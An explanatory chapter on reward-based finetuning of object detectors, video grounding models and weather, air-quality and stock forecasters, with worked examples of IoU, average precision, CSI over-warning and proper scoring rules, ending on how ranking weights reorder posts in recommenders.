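Detection metrics are based on intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a labelled box reaches a threshold. Each labelled object can match only one predicted box, so a second box around the same object counts as a mistake.

Average precision (AP) also takes the detector's confidences into account. The evaluation program pools the boxes of one class from all images and sorts them by confidence. Going down the list, it tracks precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of labelled objects found so far). AP is the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose the images contain four pedestrians and the detector returns five boxes.

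| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.80 | No | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | Yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.30 | No | 3/5 | 3/4 |

Each correct box adds a quarter to recall, so AP is ¼ · (1 + 1 + ¾) = 0.69. If the wrong box ranked third had a confidence of 0.60 instead of 0.80, AP would rise to 0.75, although the boxes' positions in the image would not change.

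Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. On COCO, a standard collection of photographs with 80 object classes, it is also an average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

### Boxes as tokens

In 2023, Pinto and colleagues applied REINFORCE to a detector that writes each box as six tokens. Four are coordinates, each rounded to one of 1,000 values, and the other two are the class and the confidence. After ordinary training on labels, the model found too few objects, with an average recall of 54.4% when limited to 100 boxes per image.

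For each image, the training program then sampled two sets of boxes and used the reward of the second as the baseline for the first. To improve recall, the team set the reward to the number of labelled objects matched, minus 0.3 for each duplicate box. Suppose a photograph shows three cyclists. If the first set matches two of them and has one duplicate box, its reward is 1.7. If the second set matches only one cyclist, its reward is 1, so training makes the first set more likely. The reward does not penalize boxes that match no object, which suits a recall metric but not a user who wants few false alarms. Training with this reward raised average recall to 68.4%.

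The team couldn't split mAP into a score for each image, so they instead averaged the recall reward over several IoU thresholds and weighted the classes by how often they occur. They also trained the confidence token with an ordinary supervised loss to predict the IoU of the model's own sampled boxes. Together, these changes raised mAP from 39.2% to 54.3%, with most of the gain in the first 20,000 of 100,000 steps. The team saw no significant divergence between the rewards for single images and the pooled metric.

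Pix2seq, an earlier detector of the same type with an image encoder of the same size, reached 47.1% mAP. Its developers had added fake boxes to the training data because it returned too few boxes. Pinto's model overcame the same weakness without fake boxes. Its average recall rose by almost 13 points during the mAP training, so finding more objects probably accounts for much of the improvement, although the paper doesn't measure this separately from the effect of better confidence scores.

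The same algorithm produced the three-point rise in panoptic quality described earlier. When the team inspected the images, the finetuned model seemed to produce fewer incoherent segments, especially around small objects.

### What GRPO corrects

More recent detectors of this type use GRPO. In *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction*, Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2025) built the detector Rex-Omni from a 3-billion-parameter language model that accepts images. They first trained it on 22 million labelled images, which took about eight days on 64 GPUs. They then trained it with GRPO for about one day on 8 GPUs, using 66,000 examples and sampling eight sets of boxes for each.

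The reward compares each of the n labelled objects with the predicted box that overlaps it most. The object contributes the IoU of that box if the class is right, and zero otherwise. If S is the sum of these contributions and the model returned m boxes, then S/n acts as recall and S/m as precision. The reward is their harmonic mean, known as an F1 score, which simplifies to

R = 2S / (n + m)

If the model returns one box for each of three cyclists, all with an IoU of 0.8, the reward is 4.8/6 = 0.8. If it returns every box twice, the reward falls to 4.8/9 = 0.53.

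Jiang and colleagues also report F1 scores instead of mAP, because models like theirs often lack reliable confidence scores. The table shows F1 before and after GRPO at a loose and a very strict IoU threshold. LVIS has 1,203 classes, many of them rare. VisDrone consists of aerial traffic images, and the images in Dense200 average 91 objects each.

| Test images | IoU 0.5, before | IoU 0.5, after | IoU 0.95, before | IoU 0.95, after |
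|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 68.2 | 72.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| LVIS | 60.3 | 64.3 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| VisDrone | 55.6 | 61.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Dense200 | 60.2 | 78.4 | 10.6 | 10.3 |

GRPO improved every score at the loose threshold but hardly changed the scores at the strict one, so it didn't make the boxes fit more tightly. Likewise, on COCO images where both versions of the model had found every object and returned the right number of boxes, F1 averaged over thresholds rose only from 63.0 to 63.5.

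The gains came mostly from correcting two other faults. In use, the model sometimes repeated the same box many times or drew one box around almost the whole image. During supervised training, it always continues from a correct list of boxes, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes or deciding when to stop.

Deleting the repeated boxes from the supervised model's output raised its VisDrone score from 55.6 to 62.3. The GRPO model reached 62.1 with the same clean-up, so GRPO's entire advantage on these images came from avoiding repetition. The clean-up relies on the true number of objects, so it couldn't be used in practice without changes. On Dense200, excluding cases with one huge box reduced the gap between the two models from 19 points to 7.

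The team also sampled eight sets of boxes per image from the supervised model and kept the set closest to the labels. On COCO, these sets scored 72.6, slightly more than the GRPO model. The supervised model could therefore already produce answers of this quality, and GRPO made them more likely. On Dense200, however, the best of eight scored 50.6, far below the GRPO model's 78.4.

Other teams have used different rewards. *GroundAnything* (2026) weights finding the complete set of objects at 0.7 and strict localisation at 0.3. *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 if the average IoU of the matched boxes is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, plus a term for the correct output format. An average IoU of 0.55 earns as much as a perfect match, so this reward doesn't train the model to improve its boxes once the average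 is above 0.5.

### Would the same training help ordinary detectors?

Detectors that return coordinates directly still fit boxes more tightly. DINO, one such detector, scored 21.1 at the strict threshold, compared with 15.9 for Rex-Omni. Rex-Omni scored higher at the loose threshold, 72.0 to 68.8, and unlike DINO it wasn't trained on COCO.

DINO is one of the detection transformers (DETR), which return a fixed number of candidate boxes at once, each with a score. During training, Hungarian matching assigns each labelled object to exactly one candidate, and the remaining candidates are treated as background, so the loss already penalises duplicates. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning plays the same role for token-based detectors as this matching does for DETR.

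The paper also tested whether reinforcement learning could help DETR-style models. It sampled outputs from one of them, SAM 3, by randomly keeping or dropping each candidate. The best of eight samples scored 3.4 points below SAM 3's usual output, while the best of eight from the token-based Falcon Perception scored 6.9 points above that model's usual output. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning is unlikely to help DETR-style models.

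The evidence seems too narrow to support that conclusion. Randomly keeping or dropping boxes changes which ones the model returns, but not where their edges lie. Dailey and colleagues also found, using evolution strategies, that training can succeed even when every sample is worse than the current output. Still, a DETR-style detector clearly has less to gain from a reward that mainly discourages duplicates.

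### Keeping the coordinates continuous

*GIRL-DETR* (Zhang, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) finetuned a DETR-style model on rewards without turning its outputs into tokens. The model takes a video and a sentence describing an event, and predicts candidate time segments for the event instead of boxes. The reward r is a candidate's temporal IoU with the closest labelled segment. If the event lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the model returns 12 to 22, the two segments overlap for 8 of the 12 seconds they cover in total, so r = 0.67.

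After supervised training, the team froze everything except three small networks at the end of the model. These return each candidate's boundaries, a class score for whether it shows the event, and an estimate of its IoU. Training then had three stages of ten epochs each:

1. **Anchor refinement** takes the candidate with the highest class score and moves its boundaries towards the closest labelled segment. It uses ordinary supervised losses and no reward.
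2. **Reward-weighted regression** does the same for several top candidates, with a weight on each candidate's error proportional to its reward. If two candidates have rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The targets are the labels, whereas Peters and Schaal's robots trained on the commands they had tried.
3. **Policy gradient optimisation** treats the candidates as a GRPO group and adds a policy gradient loss to the regression loss from the second stage.

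The third stage needs a probability for each candidate. The team computed it from the class scores cᵢ alone,

πᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)

where τ is a constant, and minimised −Σ Aᵢ log πᵢ, where Aᵢ is the candidate's GRPO advantage. Since the boundaries don't appear in πᵢ and a separate network produces them, this loss can't move them. It only changes the order of the candidates, and the boundaries move only through the regression loss. To move them with a policy gradient, the team would have had to give them a distribution, as Zhao and colleagues did by adding noise to box coordinates.

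The loss can be simplified further. The advantages add up to zero, so the denominator of πᵢ cancels and leaves

L = −(1/τ) · Σ Aᵢ · cᵢ

Suppose three candidates have rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so training lowers the first candidate's score and raises the third's, even if the third already ranks first. The loss has no minimum, much like the DPO loss for Gaussian outputs, so the scores would keep spreading apart as training continued. The team limited this by reducing the weight of the policy gradient over time.

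On QVHighlights, a dataset of videos about 150 seconds long, the three stages raised mAP from 49.38% to 50.10%. The table gives other measures for several versions. Its first two columns show how often the top candidate's temporal IoU reached 0.5 or 0.7.

| Training | IoU of at least 0.5 | IoU of at least 0.7 | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 72.13% | 56.77% | 66.03% |
| Third stage only | 71.16% | 55.48% | 65.26% |
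| Second and third stages | 72.26% | 55.74% | 65.50% |
| All three stages | 73.03% | 56.77% | 66.53% |
| All three stages, nothing frozen | 70.19% | 54.77% | 65.02% |

The third stage alone made the supervised model worse. Adding the second stage raised only one of the three measures above the supervised model's score. The full method beat the supervised model on two measures and matched it on the third, but it includes anchor refinement, which doesn't use the reward. Zhang and colleagues don't give a final score for anchor refinement alone, so it is unclear how much of the small improvement came from the reward.

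Freezing part of the model mattered more than any single stage. With nothing frozen, mAP fell to 45.56%, almost four points below the supervised model. Updating all of Rex-Omni's parameters did no such damage, but Rex-Omni is a large model and its training used a KL penalty.

The team also applied the three stages to four other models and improved every measure they reported.

| Model | mAP before | mAP after | Gain |
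|---|---|---|---|
| UniVTG | 32.59% | 34.20% | 1.61 |
| QD-DETR | 41.24% | 42.36% | 1.12 |
| VideoLights | 48.44% | 49.40% | 0.96 |
| CG-DETR | 44.93% | 45.49% | 0.56 |

These gains are consistent but much smaller than those Pinto's and Jiang's teams achieved. MetricOpt, which also froze most of its detector, used a learned surrogate to raise average precision by 3.6 points.

A developer can also leave the detector unchanged and train a second model to adjust its boxes. *Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization* (2026) does this with PPO and shows that such training can be very sensitive to the reward. Combining an IoU reward with a penalty for departing from constant motion reduced mAP from 0.490 to 0.035 on VOC, another detection dataset.

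### Which boxes do people prefer?

All of these rewards treat the labelled box as the ideal answer. *Humans Disagree with the IoU for Measuring Object Detector Localization Error* (Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues, 2022) tested this by showing more than 70 people pairs of boxes with the same IoU, one too small and one too large. People preferred the large box at IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but mostly had no preference at 0.9. For objects with a recognisable front, they also preferred boxes shifted towards the front over equally inaccurate ones shifted towards the back.

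Strafforello, Kayhan and colleagues (2024) repeated the size test with real detectors in *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference*. They found that three popular detectors return boxes that are too large about as often as boxes that are too small. They then multiplied the area of each box by 0.5, 0.67, 1, 1.5 or 2 and asked 123 people which version or versions best identified the object. For all three detectors, people chose the enlarged boxes more often than the original or smaller ones. The table gives the average precision of one detector, Faster R-CNN, after the same changes, at a threshold of 0.5 and averaged over the usual ten thresholds.

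| Area multiplied by | AP, ten thresholds | AP, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.67 | 5.1% | 37.1% |
| 1 | 36.7% | 54.1% |
| 1.5 | 5.5% | 38.4% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The collapse follows from the definition of IoU. Doubling the area of a perfect box reduces its IoU with the label to exactly 0.5, so even a slight error in the original box puts the IoU below the lowest threshold. A perfect box enlarged to 1.5 times its area has an IoU of 0.67 and fails six of the ten thresholds.

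To train a detector to return larger boxes, the team changed the loss on each box's width and height. Let x be the predicted width minus the labelled width, and let ℓ(x) be the usual loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The new loss is

L(x) = √α · ℓ(x) if x < 0, and ℓ(x) / √α otherwise

With α = 10, the penalty for a box that is too narrow is ten times the penalty for one that is too wide by the same amount. This penalty is close to the pinball loss from the shop example, and for large errors its average is lowest when the model predicts the α/(1 + α) quantile, which is 0.91 here. After finetuning with α = 10, between 80% and 90% of the detectors' boxes were larger than the labels. Faster R-CNN's boxes averaged 1.21 times the labelled size with α = 10 and 1.41 times with α = 100.

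In a final test, people chose between four versions of each of 45 boxes from Faster R-CNN. The table gives the results of 660 judgments.

| Objects | Original | α = 10 | α = 100 | Original, area × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.4% | 37.1% | 21.2% | 14.2% |
| Small | 17.0% | 31.9% | 26.6% | 24.5% |
| Medium | 27.9% | 39.5% | 16.7% | 15.8% |
| Large | 38.0% | 40.3% | 19.9% | 1.9% |

The moderate version won in every group, but its lead over the original was statistically significant only for small objects and for all objects together. The moderate version received 37.1% of the votes and the original 27.4%, which in a Bradley–Terry model means that people would choose the moderate version over the original about 58% of the time. The three enlarged versions together received 72.5% of the votes, slightly less than the 75% expected if people had chosen at random. The vote therefore supports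 enlarging boxes moderately, mainly for small objects, but not enlarging them in general.

The result also shows how much a measured preference can depend on the alternatives offered. Enlarging the box's area by a factor of 1.5 was popular in the first test, but came last once people could choose a slightly enlarged box.

### Should a detector follow this preference?

Strafforello and colleagues distinguish between boxes that a program passes to other software and boxes that people see. They consider a tight box reasonable for software that traces an object's outline or estimates a person's pose. Larger boxes are for people, such as those who inspect products or medical images. Looking through the results, they found that people seemed to prefer a larger box when a tight one cut off a small part, such as the candle on a cake, or when its line covered a cat's ears. People preferred a tight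 box when a larger one would have included part of a neighbouring object.

If a detector has to serve both uses, a developer could keep the tight boxes and enlarge them only on the screen. In the final vote, a finetuned version won and the fixed enlargement came last, but the fixed enlargement scaled every box by 1.5, while the winning version averaged 1.21 and enlarged the boxes around small objects more. A display rule with similar proportions might do just as well as finetuning, and it wouldn't reduce the detector's average precision.

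Finetuning is more useful when the preference depends on what the image shows, such as which end of an animal is the front. A reward model that takes both the image and the box as input could represent such a preference, but a loss on width and height alone can't. None of the detection studies described here trained such a reward model on people's choices.

The boxes people like are also not necessarily the ones that help them. *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert, 2024) asked people to count sea creatures in 30 images, with about 36 participants for each kind of marking. It measured trust with a questionnaire scored out of 100.

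| Markings | Average counting error | Seconds per image | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 18.6 | – |
| Accurate boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 | 63.7 |
| Boxes shifted to an IoU of 0.5 | 1.3 | 29.7 | 62.5 |
| Half the boxes missing | 2.2 | 17.9 | 23.9 |
| Twice as many boxes as creatures | 2.5 | 21.9 | 28.8 |
| Accurate dots | 0.7 | 15.8 | 57.7 |

Shifting the boxes had no significant effect on accuracy or trust, but it slowed people down considerably. Missing and extra boxes harmed both accuracy and trust. de Witte and colleagues therefore recommend optimising the F1 score rather than the IoU when people will see the boxes. Rex-Omni's reward is close to the F1 score, and its gains came from correcting the kinds of mistake that did the most harm in this study. However, counting depends less on exact edges than many other tasks, such as measuring a tumour.

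People made the fewest mistakes with dots, even though their average trust was no higher than with boxes. A developer who relied only on people's opinions might therefore have kept the boxes. The shifted boxes were the same size as the accurate ones, so the study doesn't show whether enlarged boxes help. A developer could compare people's errors and speed with tight and enlarged boxes on the real task before changing the detector's loss.

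## What has been achieved with forecasters?

Reward finetuning has improved forecasts of rain and temperature extremes, but it has often made another measure worse. Most of the evidence comes from generative forecasters, which can sample several futures from the same starting state. The main exception for weather is BeamVQ, which uses a deterministic forecaster and therefore needs to quantise its forecast to produce candidates.

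### Why squared error smooths out storms

Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of four neighbouring grid squares, each equally likely, and leave the other three dry. The table gives the expected total squared error of three forecasts over the four squares.

| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 20 mm in one square | 600 |
| No rain anywhere | 400 |
| 5 mm in every square | 300 |

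The first forecast puts a realistic storm in the wrong square three times out of four. When it does, it is penalized twice, once for the rain it missed and once for the rain it predicted that didn't fall. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and here it makes a realistic storm score worse than a forecast of no rain. The best-scoring forecast is the mean, 5 mm everywhere. As forecasts reach further ahead, the storm could be in more places, so the mean becomes even flatter.

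A reservoir manager may be happy with the mean, because the total over the four squares is right. A flood forecaster who issues warnings at 16 mm would never issue one using the mean. The forecaster wants to know that 20 mm is possible and roughly where, and would probably accept an error of one square in the location.

### WeatherCraft before reward training

WeatherCraft, Li and colleagues' token-based weather model, avoids this averaging by sampling complete weather maps. It represents each day's global weather (69 variables on a 1.5-degree grid) as 37,800 tokens. A transformer with about 460 million parameters uses the previous two days to generate the next day's tokens on three grids, from coarse to fine, sampling all the tokens of each grid at once. It repeats this process for each further day.

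Most of WeatherCraft's advantage over other models comes from this design and from ordinary pretraining. Before any reward training, the mean of eight sampled forecasts had 5.1% less error than the best deterministic model at five days ahead and 17.6% less at 15 days, though it was very slightly worse at one day. The comparison favours WeatherCraft at long range because averaging eight forecasts smooths out details that no model can predict, while each deterministic model had only one forecast. WeatherCraft was 18 times faster than GenCast, a diffusion model that also produced eight forecasts, but scored about 3% worse on its whole set of forecasts at 15 days.

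### Rewards from heatwaves and an ocean model

Li and colleagues then finetuned two copies of WeatherCraft with GRPO, each with a different reward. Both rewards use the critical success index (CSI), which is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms. BeamVQ also used CSI.

The land reward is the average of the CSI for warm spells and the CSI for cold spells. These are spells of at least three days on which a place is warmer than the 90th percentile for the time of year, or colder than the 10th. For the ocean reward, a frozen ocean model predicts sea surface temperature from each forecast's wind, air temperature and pressure. The reward is the CSI for unusually warm water three to ten days ahead. GRPO needs only the final score, so the team didn't have to backpropagate through the ocean model.

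Ordinary GRPO gives every day of a forecast the same credit, even if a good first three days led into a bad second week. The team therefore also tried a branching version. It samples two versions of days 1 to 3, continues each in two ways from day 4, and continues each of those in two ways from day 7, which gives eight complete forecasts. The advantage of a branch is

A = ( mean reward of its forecasts − mean reward of its sibling's forecasts ) / ( standard deviation of all eight rewards )

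Eight forecasts might split into two groups of four, with each group sharing an opening. If the first group has an average CSI of 0.20, the second has an average of 0.16, and the standard deviation is 0.04, then the tokens of the first opening get an advantage of 1 and those of the second get −1. At later branches, the comparison is only between forecasts with the same past.

The table shows the results for 128 starting dates that the team hadn't used in training. The last column is the average error across all weather variables in the ocean task, in standard deviations.

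| Training | Land CSI | Land task: air temperature error | Ocean CSI | Ocean task: weather error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1767 | 3.34 K | 0.5561 | 0.503 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.1791 | 3.36 K | 0.5576 | 0.505 |
| Branching GRPO | 0.1822 | 3.39 K | 0.5598 | 0.509 |

Branching GRPO raised the land CSI by 0.00554, or about 3%, and the ocean CSI by 0.00374. The team also ran the ocean model on the weather that actually occurred. Branching GRPO closed 7.38% of the gap to that run, which implies that even a perfect weather forecast would have raised the ocean CSI only to about 0.61. The errors left in that run come from the ocean model, so no change to WeatherCraft can remove them.

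In the paper's example of a heatwave in the North Pacific in August 2020, the regional CSI rose from 0.571 to 0.626. This gain is about 15 times the average, so it is a poor guide to what users should expect.

Branching gained more than twice as much as ordinary GRPO on both tasks. It also gave more weight to the coarse tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of branching. On both tasks, the branching model did best on the validation data after the last of its 100 updates, which suggests longer training might have helped.

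The gains came with increases of about 1% in the errors for air temperature and for the weather as a whole. The training included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02, which limited the increases but didn't prevent them.

### Why rewarding extremes leads to over-warning

A model can maximise a reward that counts only hits by warning of a heatwave everywhere, every day. The critical success index (CSI) penalises false alarms, but it still encourages a model to warn more often than events occur.

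To see why, let H be the expected number of hits, F the expected number of false alarms and N the number of events, so that CSI is roughly H/(N + F) when the counts are large. Adding a warning for a place where the chance of an event is p adds p to the hits and 1 − p to the false alarms. The new ratio is (H + p)/(N + F + 1 − p), which is higher than the old one whenever

p > CSI / (1 + CSI)

At a CSI of 0.18, about the level in the land task, a model improves its expected score by warning of any event with a chance above 15%. At a CSI of 0.56, this threshold rises to 36%. Harder events have a lower CSI and therefore a lower threshold, so a model trained on CSI should over-warn most for the events that are hardest to predict.

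For example, a forecast with five times too many warnings can have a higher CSI than one with the right number. If 100 places each have a 20% chance of heavy rain, warning all of them gives 20 hits and 80 false alarms, for a CSI of 20/100 = 0.20. Warning 20 of them at random gives 4 hits, 16 misses and 16 false alarms, for a CSI of 4/36 = 0.11.

Some users want extra warnings, because a missed flood can do far more harm than a false alarm. But the limit in the formula depends on how predictable the event is, not on how much damage it does. WeatherCraft's higher temperature errors may be a sign of over-warning, but we can't tell from the results above, because CSI combines misses and false alarms.

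### Two forecasters trained to avoid false alarms

The clearest evidence of the conflict comes from radar forecasts of rain over the next three hours. *SynCast* (Xu, Gong et al., 2025) finetuned a diffusion model with DPO. Training the model to prefer forecasts with a high critical success index (CSI) kept raising CSI but also raised the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out to be wrong. Training it to prefer forecasts with few false alarms lowered both.

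They solved this by training on the two measures in turn. For each radar sequence, the program samples several forecasts and adds their average as another candidate. At each time step, it picks the best and the worst frame, then joins the best frames into a preferred sequence and the worst into a rejected one. The first stage of DPO uses pairs chosen by false alarm ratio. The second uses pairs chosen by CSI, with an extra loss term to preserve the gains from the first stage. The table shows both measures before and after the two stages.

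| Radar data | False alarm ratio | CSI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.526 → 0.505 | 0.242 → 0.251 |
| France | 0.467 → 0.461 | 0.236 → 0.242 |
| Hong Kong | 0.495 → 0.491 | 0.242 → 0.251 |

Both measures improved on all three datasets. The extra term seems to matter less than the order of training. Without the extra term, the US false alarm ratio was 0.511 and the CSI was the same.

Xu and colleagues also finetuned DiffCast, a model that makes a deterministic forecast and adds random detail to it. Its samples differ less from one another, so the preferred and rejected forecasts were more alike and gave the model less to learn from. On the US data, its false alarm ratio improved from 0.601 to 0.570, but its CSI worsened from 0.235 to 0.229.

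*Real-Time Long Horizon Air Quality Forecasting via Group-Relative Policy Optimization* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes FAKER-Air, a forecaster of fine-particle pollution in East Asia. The team started from Aurora, a general model of the atmosphere, and trained it first on regional labels, then using GRPO with rewards based on air quality categories. They report 47.3% fewer false alarms than after supervised training alone. Wizwand's leaderboard *Air Quality Forecasting on East Asian air quality PM2.5 2023 (test)* lists the results by category, in percent.

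| | Aurora | After supervised training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 2.2 | 32.9 | 17.3 |
| CSI, good air | 27.0 | 23.8 | 34.2 |
| CSI, moderate air | 22.6 | 31.4 | 29.0 |
| CSI, bad air | 6.1 | 29.0 | 26.4 |
| CSI, very bad air | 1.5 | 21.3 | 17.6 |
| Average CSI | 14.3 | 26.4 | 26.8 |

The average barely changed, because GRPO improved the forecasts of good air and worsened the other three categories. For coarser particles, Wizwand's *Air Quality Forecasting on East Asian air quality PM10 2023 (test)* shows the same pattern and a slightly lower average CSI. The fall from 21.3 to 17.6 in the category that matters most for health is hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' claim, in their conference slides, that GRPO removes false alarms while "strictly preserving high-pollution cores".

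A false alarm rate means little by itself, as Aurora's column shows. Aurora had by far the fewest false alarms, but its CSI for very bad air was close to zero, as one would expect from a model that almost never predicts very bad air.

### A rain forecaster with a frequency term

Apple's FitzRoy forecasts rain over the continental United States up to 24 hours ahead (Sener, Avati and colleagues, 2026, *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion*). It turns rain maps into tokens and generates a new map by filling in a hidden grid over 32 steps. After ordinary training, the team finetuned it with a policy gradient, sampling ten maps for the same situation and comparing each map's reward with the average reward of the other nine.

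The reward has two parts. The first is the fractions skill score, which compares the share of rainy squares in a neighbourhood 25 km wide instead of comparing single squares. If pᵢ is the forecast share around square i and oᵢ the observed share, the score is

FSS = 1 − Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)² / Σ(pᵢ² + oᵢ²)

Suppose one square in a row is wet, the forecast puts the rain one square to the right, and each neighbourhood is three squares wide. The forecast and observed shares are then each ⅓ in three neighbourhoods, two of which are the same, so the score is 1 − (2/9)/(6/9) = 0.67. CSI would be zero. Comparing neighbourhoods removes much of the double penalty, so a forecast of a sharp storm in nearly the right place can score better than a blurred one.

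The second part is the frequency bias, the number of forecast events divided by the number of observed events, which should be 1. It directly counters over-warning. In the example with 100 places, warning everywhere has a frequency bias of 5 and the 20 random warnings have a bias of 1. Subtracting 0.1 for each unit by which the bias differs from 1 changes the scores from 0.20 and 0.11 to −0.20 and 0.11, so the random warnings now score higher. The term does not penalize the random warnings because it depends only on how many warnings there are, not where they are. FitzRoy's reward for hourly rainfall gives the frequency bias a weight of 0.1 and the skill score a weight of 0.9.

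The full loss also penalises leaving the base model:

L = 10 · L(reward) + 0.1 · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) + 0.0001 · L(labels)

The last term is the ordinary training loss on the rain that actually fell, and plays the same part as the real labels in reward-ranked finetuning. (The three terms have different scales, so the coefficients alone don't show how strong each one was.)

Sener and colleagues removed or changed one component of FitzRoy at a time and found that reward training contributed the most to its skill, more than access to the US weather service's own rain forecasts. Reward training raised CSI and the skill score at all lead times, especially for heavy rain. The reward for hourly rainfall gave no weight to the highest threshold, 16 mm, and the gains extended to other thresholds and neighbourhood sizes that the reward didn't use. This is good evidence that the model didn't just learn to exploit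 particular cut-offs. But all of these tests measure whether rain exceeds some level in roughly the right place, so they are similar to the reward.

The team found no loss of realism from reward training. The maps had similar amounts of fine detail and frequency bias with and without it, although the finished model slightly over-predicts heavy rain. FitzRoy's rain probabilities are well calibrated (events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time), but they come from a separate part of the model that reward training did not change.

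FitzRoy also signalled the deadly Texas floods of July 2025 up to 19 hours ahead, while the main US high-resolution model predicted far too little rain. This comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much reward training contributed. The team lowers the randomness of the sampling to issue a single forecast, so in practice FitzRoy works almost like a predictor.

### Scores that favour honest probabilities

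A frequency term corrects one symptom of a flawed reward. Proper scoring rules avoid the flaw, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

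which is lowest at q = p. With a 20% chance of a flood, forecasting 20% costs 0.16 on average, while forecasting certainty costs 0.80. Now suppose the developer scores only the days on which a flood occurred. The second term on the left disappears, and the cost is lowest at q = 1 whatever the true probability. Even a proper rule leads to over-warning if the developer applies it only to the extremes.

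The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to amounts by adding up the Brier scores for every threshold. A developer who cares mostly about floods can add up only the scores for thresholds above, say, 16 mm of rain, as long as dry days stay in the data. The score at each threshold still rewards an honest probability, so the sum does too.

Li and colleagues tested this kind of training on WeatherCraft, separately from GRPO. The model samples two forecasts, a and b, and training minimises

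½ · ( |a − y| + |b − y| − |a − b| )

where y is the weather that occurred. The first two terms reward accuracy, and the third stops the two forecasts from collapsing into one. After 15 days, this lowered the CRPS by 2.2% and the error of the average forecast by 1.0%. GRPO improved its chosen events and made the general errors worse, whereas CRPS training improved both of these general measures at every lead time reported. Li and colleagues don't give the heatwave CSI of the CRPS-trained model, so nobody can yet say which approach is better for extremes.

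A proper score helps only if the forecaster returns several quantiles or the probability of passing a threshold. For a single amount, the CRPS reduces to the absolute error, which is lowest on average at the median. In the storm example each square is dry three times out of four, so the median forecast is no rain. With quantiles or probabilities, users can set their own warning level. If a missed flood is nine times as bad as a false alarm, they should warn whenever the probability of a flood exceeds 10%.

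### A reward that already had a gradient

The CRPS has a gradient almost everywhere, and Li and colleagues trained on it without a policy gradient. Cazaux and colleagues made the opposite choice for a forecaster of stock returns. Their reward, 2 · exp(−MSE) − 1, is a smooth function of the mean squared error, and its exact gradient is

∇R = −2 · exp(−MSE) · ∇MSE

One backward pass can compute this. PPO and GRPO instead estimate it from noisy forecasts.

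The table shows the mean squared error for three stock market sectors, with the best GRPO result from four runs that froze different shares of the model.

| Sector | Before | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Industrials | 0.120 | 0.118 |
| Technology | 0.124 | 0.123 |

The largest gain is 3.5%. Picking the best of several runs by their test results tends to overstate a method's gain. PPO changed the squared error very little.

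It is also doubtful whether GRPO reduces absolute error for the financial sector, because two of the paper's tables show opposite effects. In the table of frozen layers, GRPO has an absolute error of 0.108, slightly better than the original model's 0.111. In the table of group sizes, a GRPO run with the same squared error (0.195) has an absolute error of 0.196, which is 77% worse than the original model's.

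GRPO helped more when the team moved a model to a new sector. A model trained only on financial companies had a squared error of 0.256 on technology companies, and GRPO on technology data lowered it to 0.189. But a model trained on technology companies from the start had an error of 0.131. Ordinary finetuning on the technology data might also have done as well as GRPO, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. When the team used GRPO to finetune the financial model on financial data, its error rose from 0.203 to 0.230.

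Reinforcement learning can't help with long-term consequences here, because the model's forecasts don't change the next prices in the training data. The shape of the reward limits the influence of outliers, but a developer can get the same benefit by minimising the negative reward, −R, directly. The noise might also prevent overfitting, though this could be tested with less compute by adding noise to ordinary training.

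Reinforcement learning would have a clearer purpose if the reward were the profit from a trading rule with fixed thresholds, or included a penalty that jumps when the model exceeds a risk limit. Cazaux and colleagues' general formula allows such terms, but these experiments didn't use any. The experiments also lack a control model trained for the same time on the exact gradient of the reward they did use.

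## What does alignment mean for recommender systems?

Most large recommenders, including X's system, predict several numbers for each candidate item, such as the chance of a click or the expected watch time, combine them into one score with a formula, and sort the items by that score. Developers can therefore change what users see by changing the formula, without retraining any model. The wrong item can come first because of the predictions, the weights in the formula, or the choice of what to predict.

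### How one weight can reverse a ranking

X cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5. In a system that uses only replies and likes, with the weight of a like held at 0.5, this change can reverse the order of two posts.

| | Chance of a reply | Chance of a like | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 4% | 5% | 0.565 | 0.225 |
| Post B | 1% | 50% | 0.385 | 0.300 |

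Post A ranks first with the old weight and post B ranks first with the new one, although the predictions are the same. The order changes at a weight of 7.5. More accurate predictions wouldn't show which order is better, because that depends on how much a reply is worth compared with a like.

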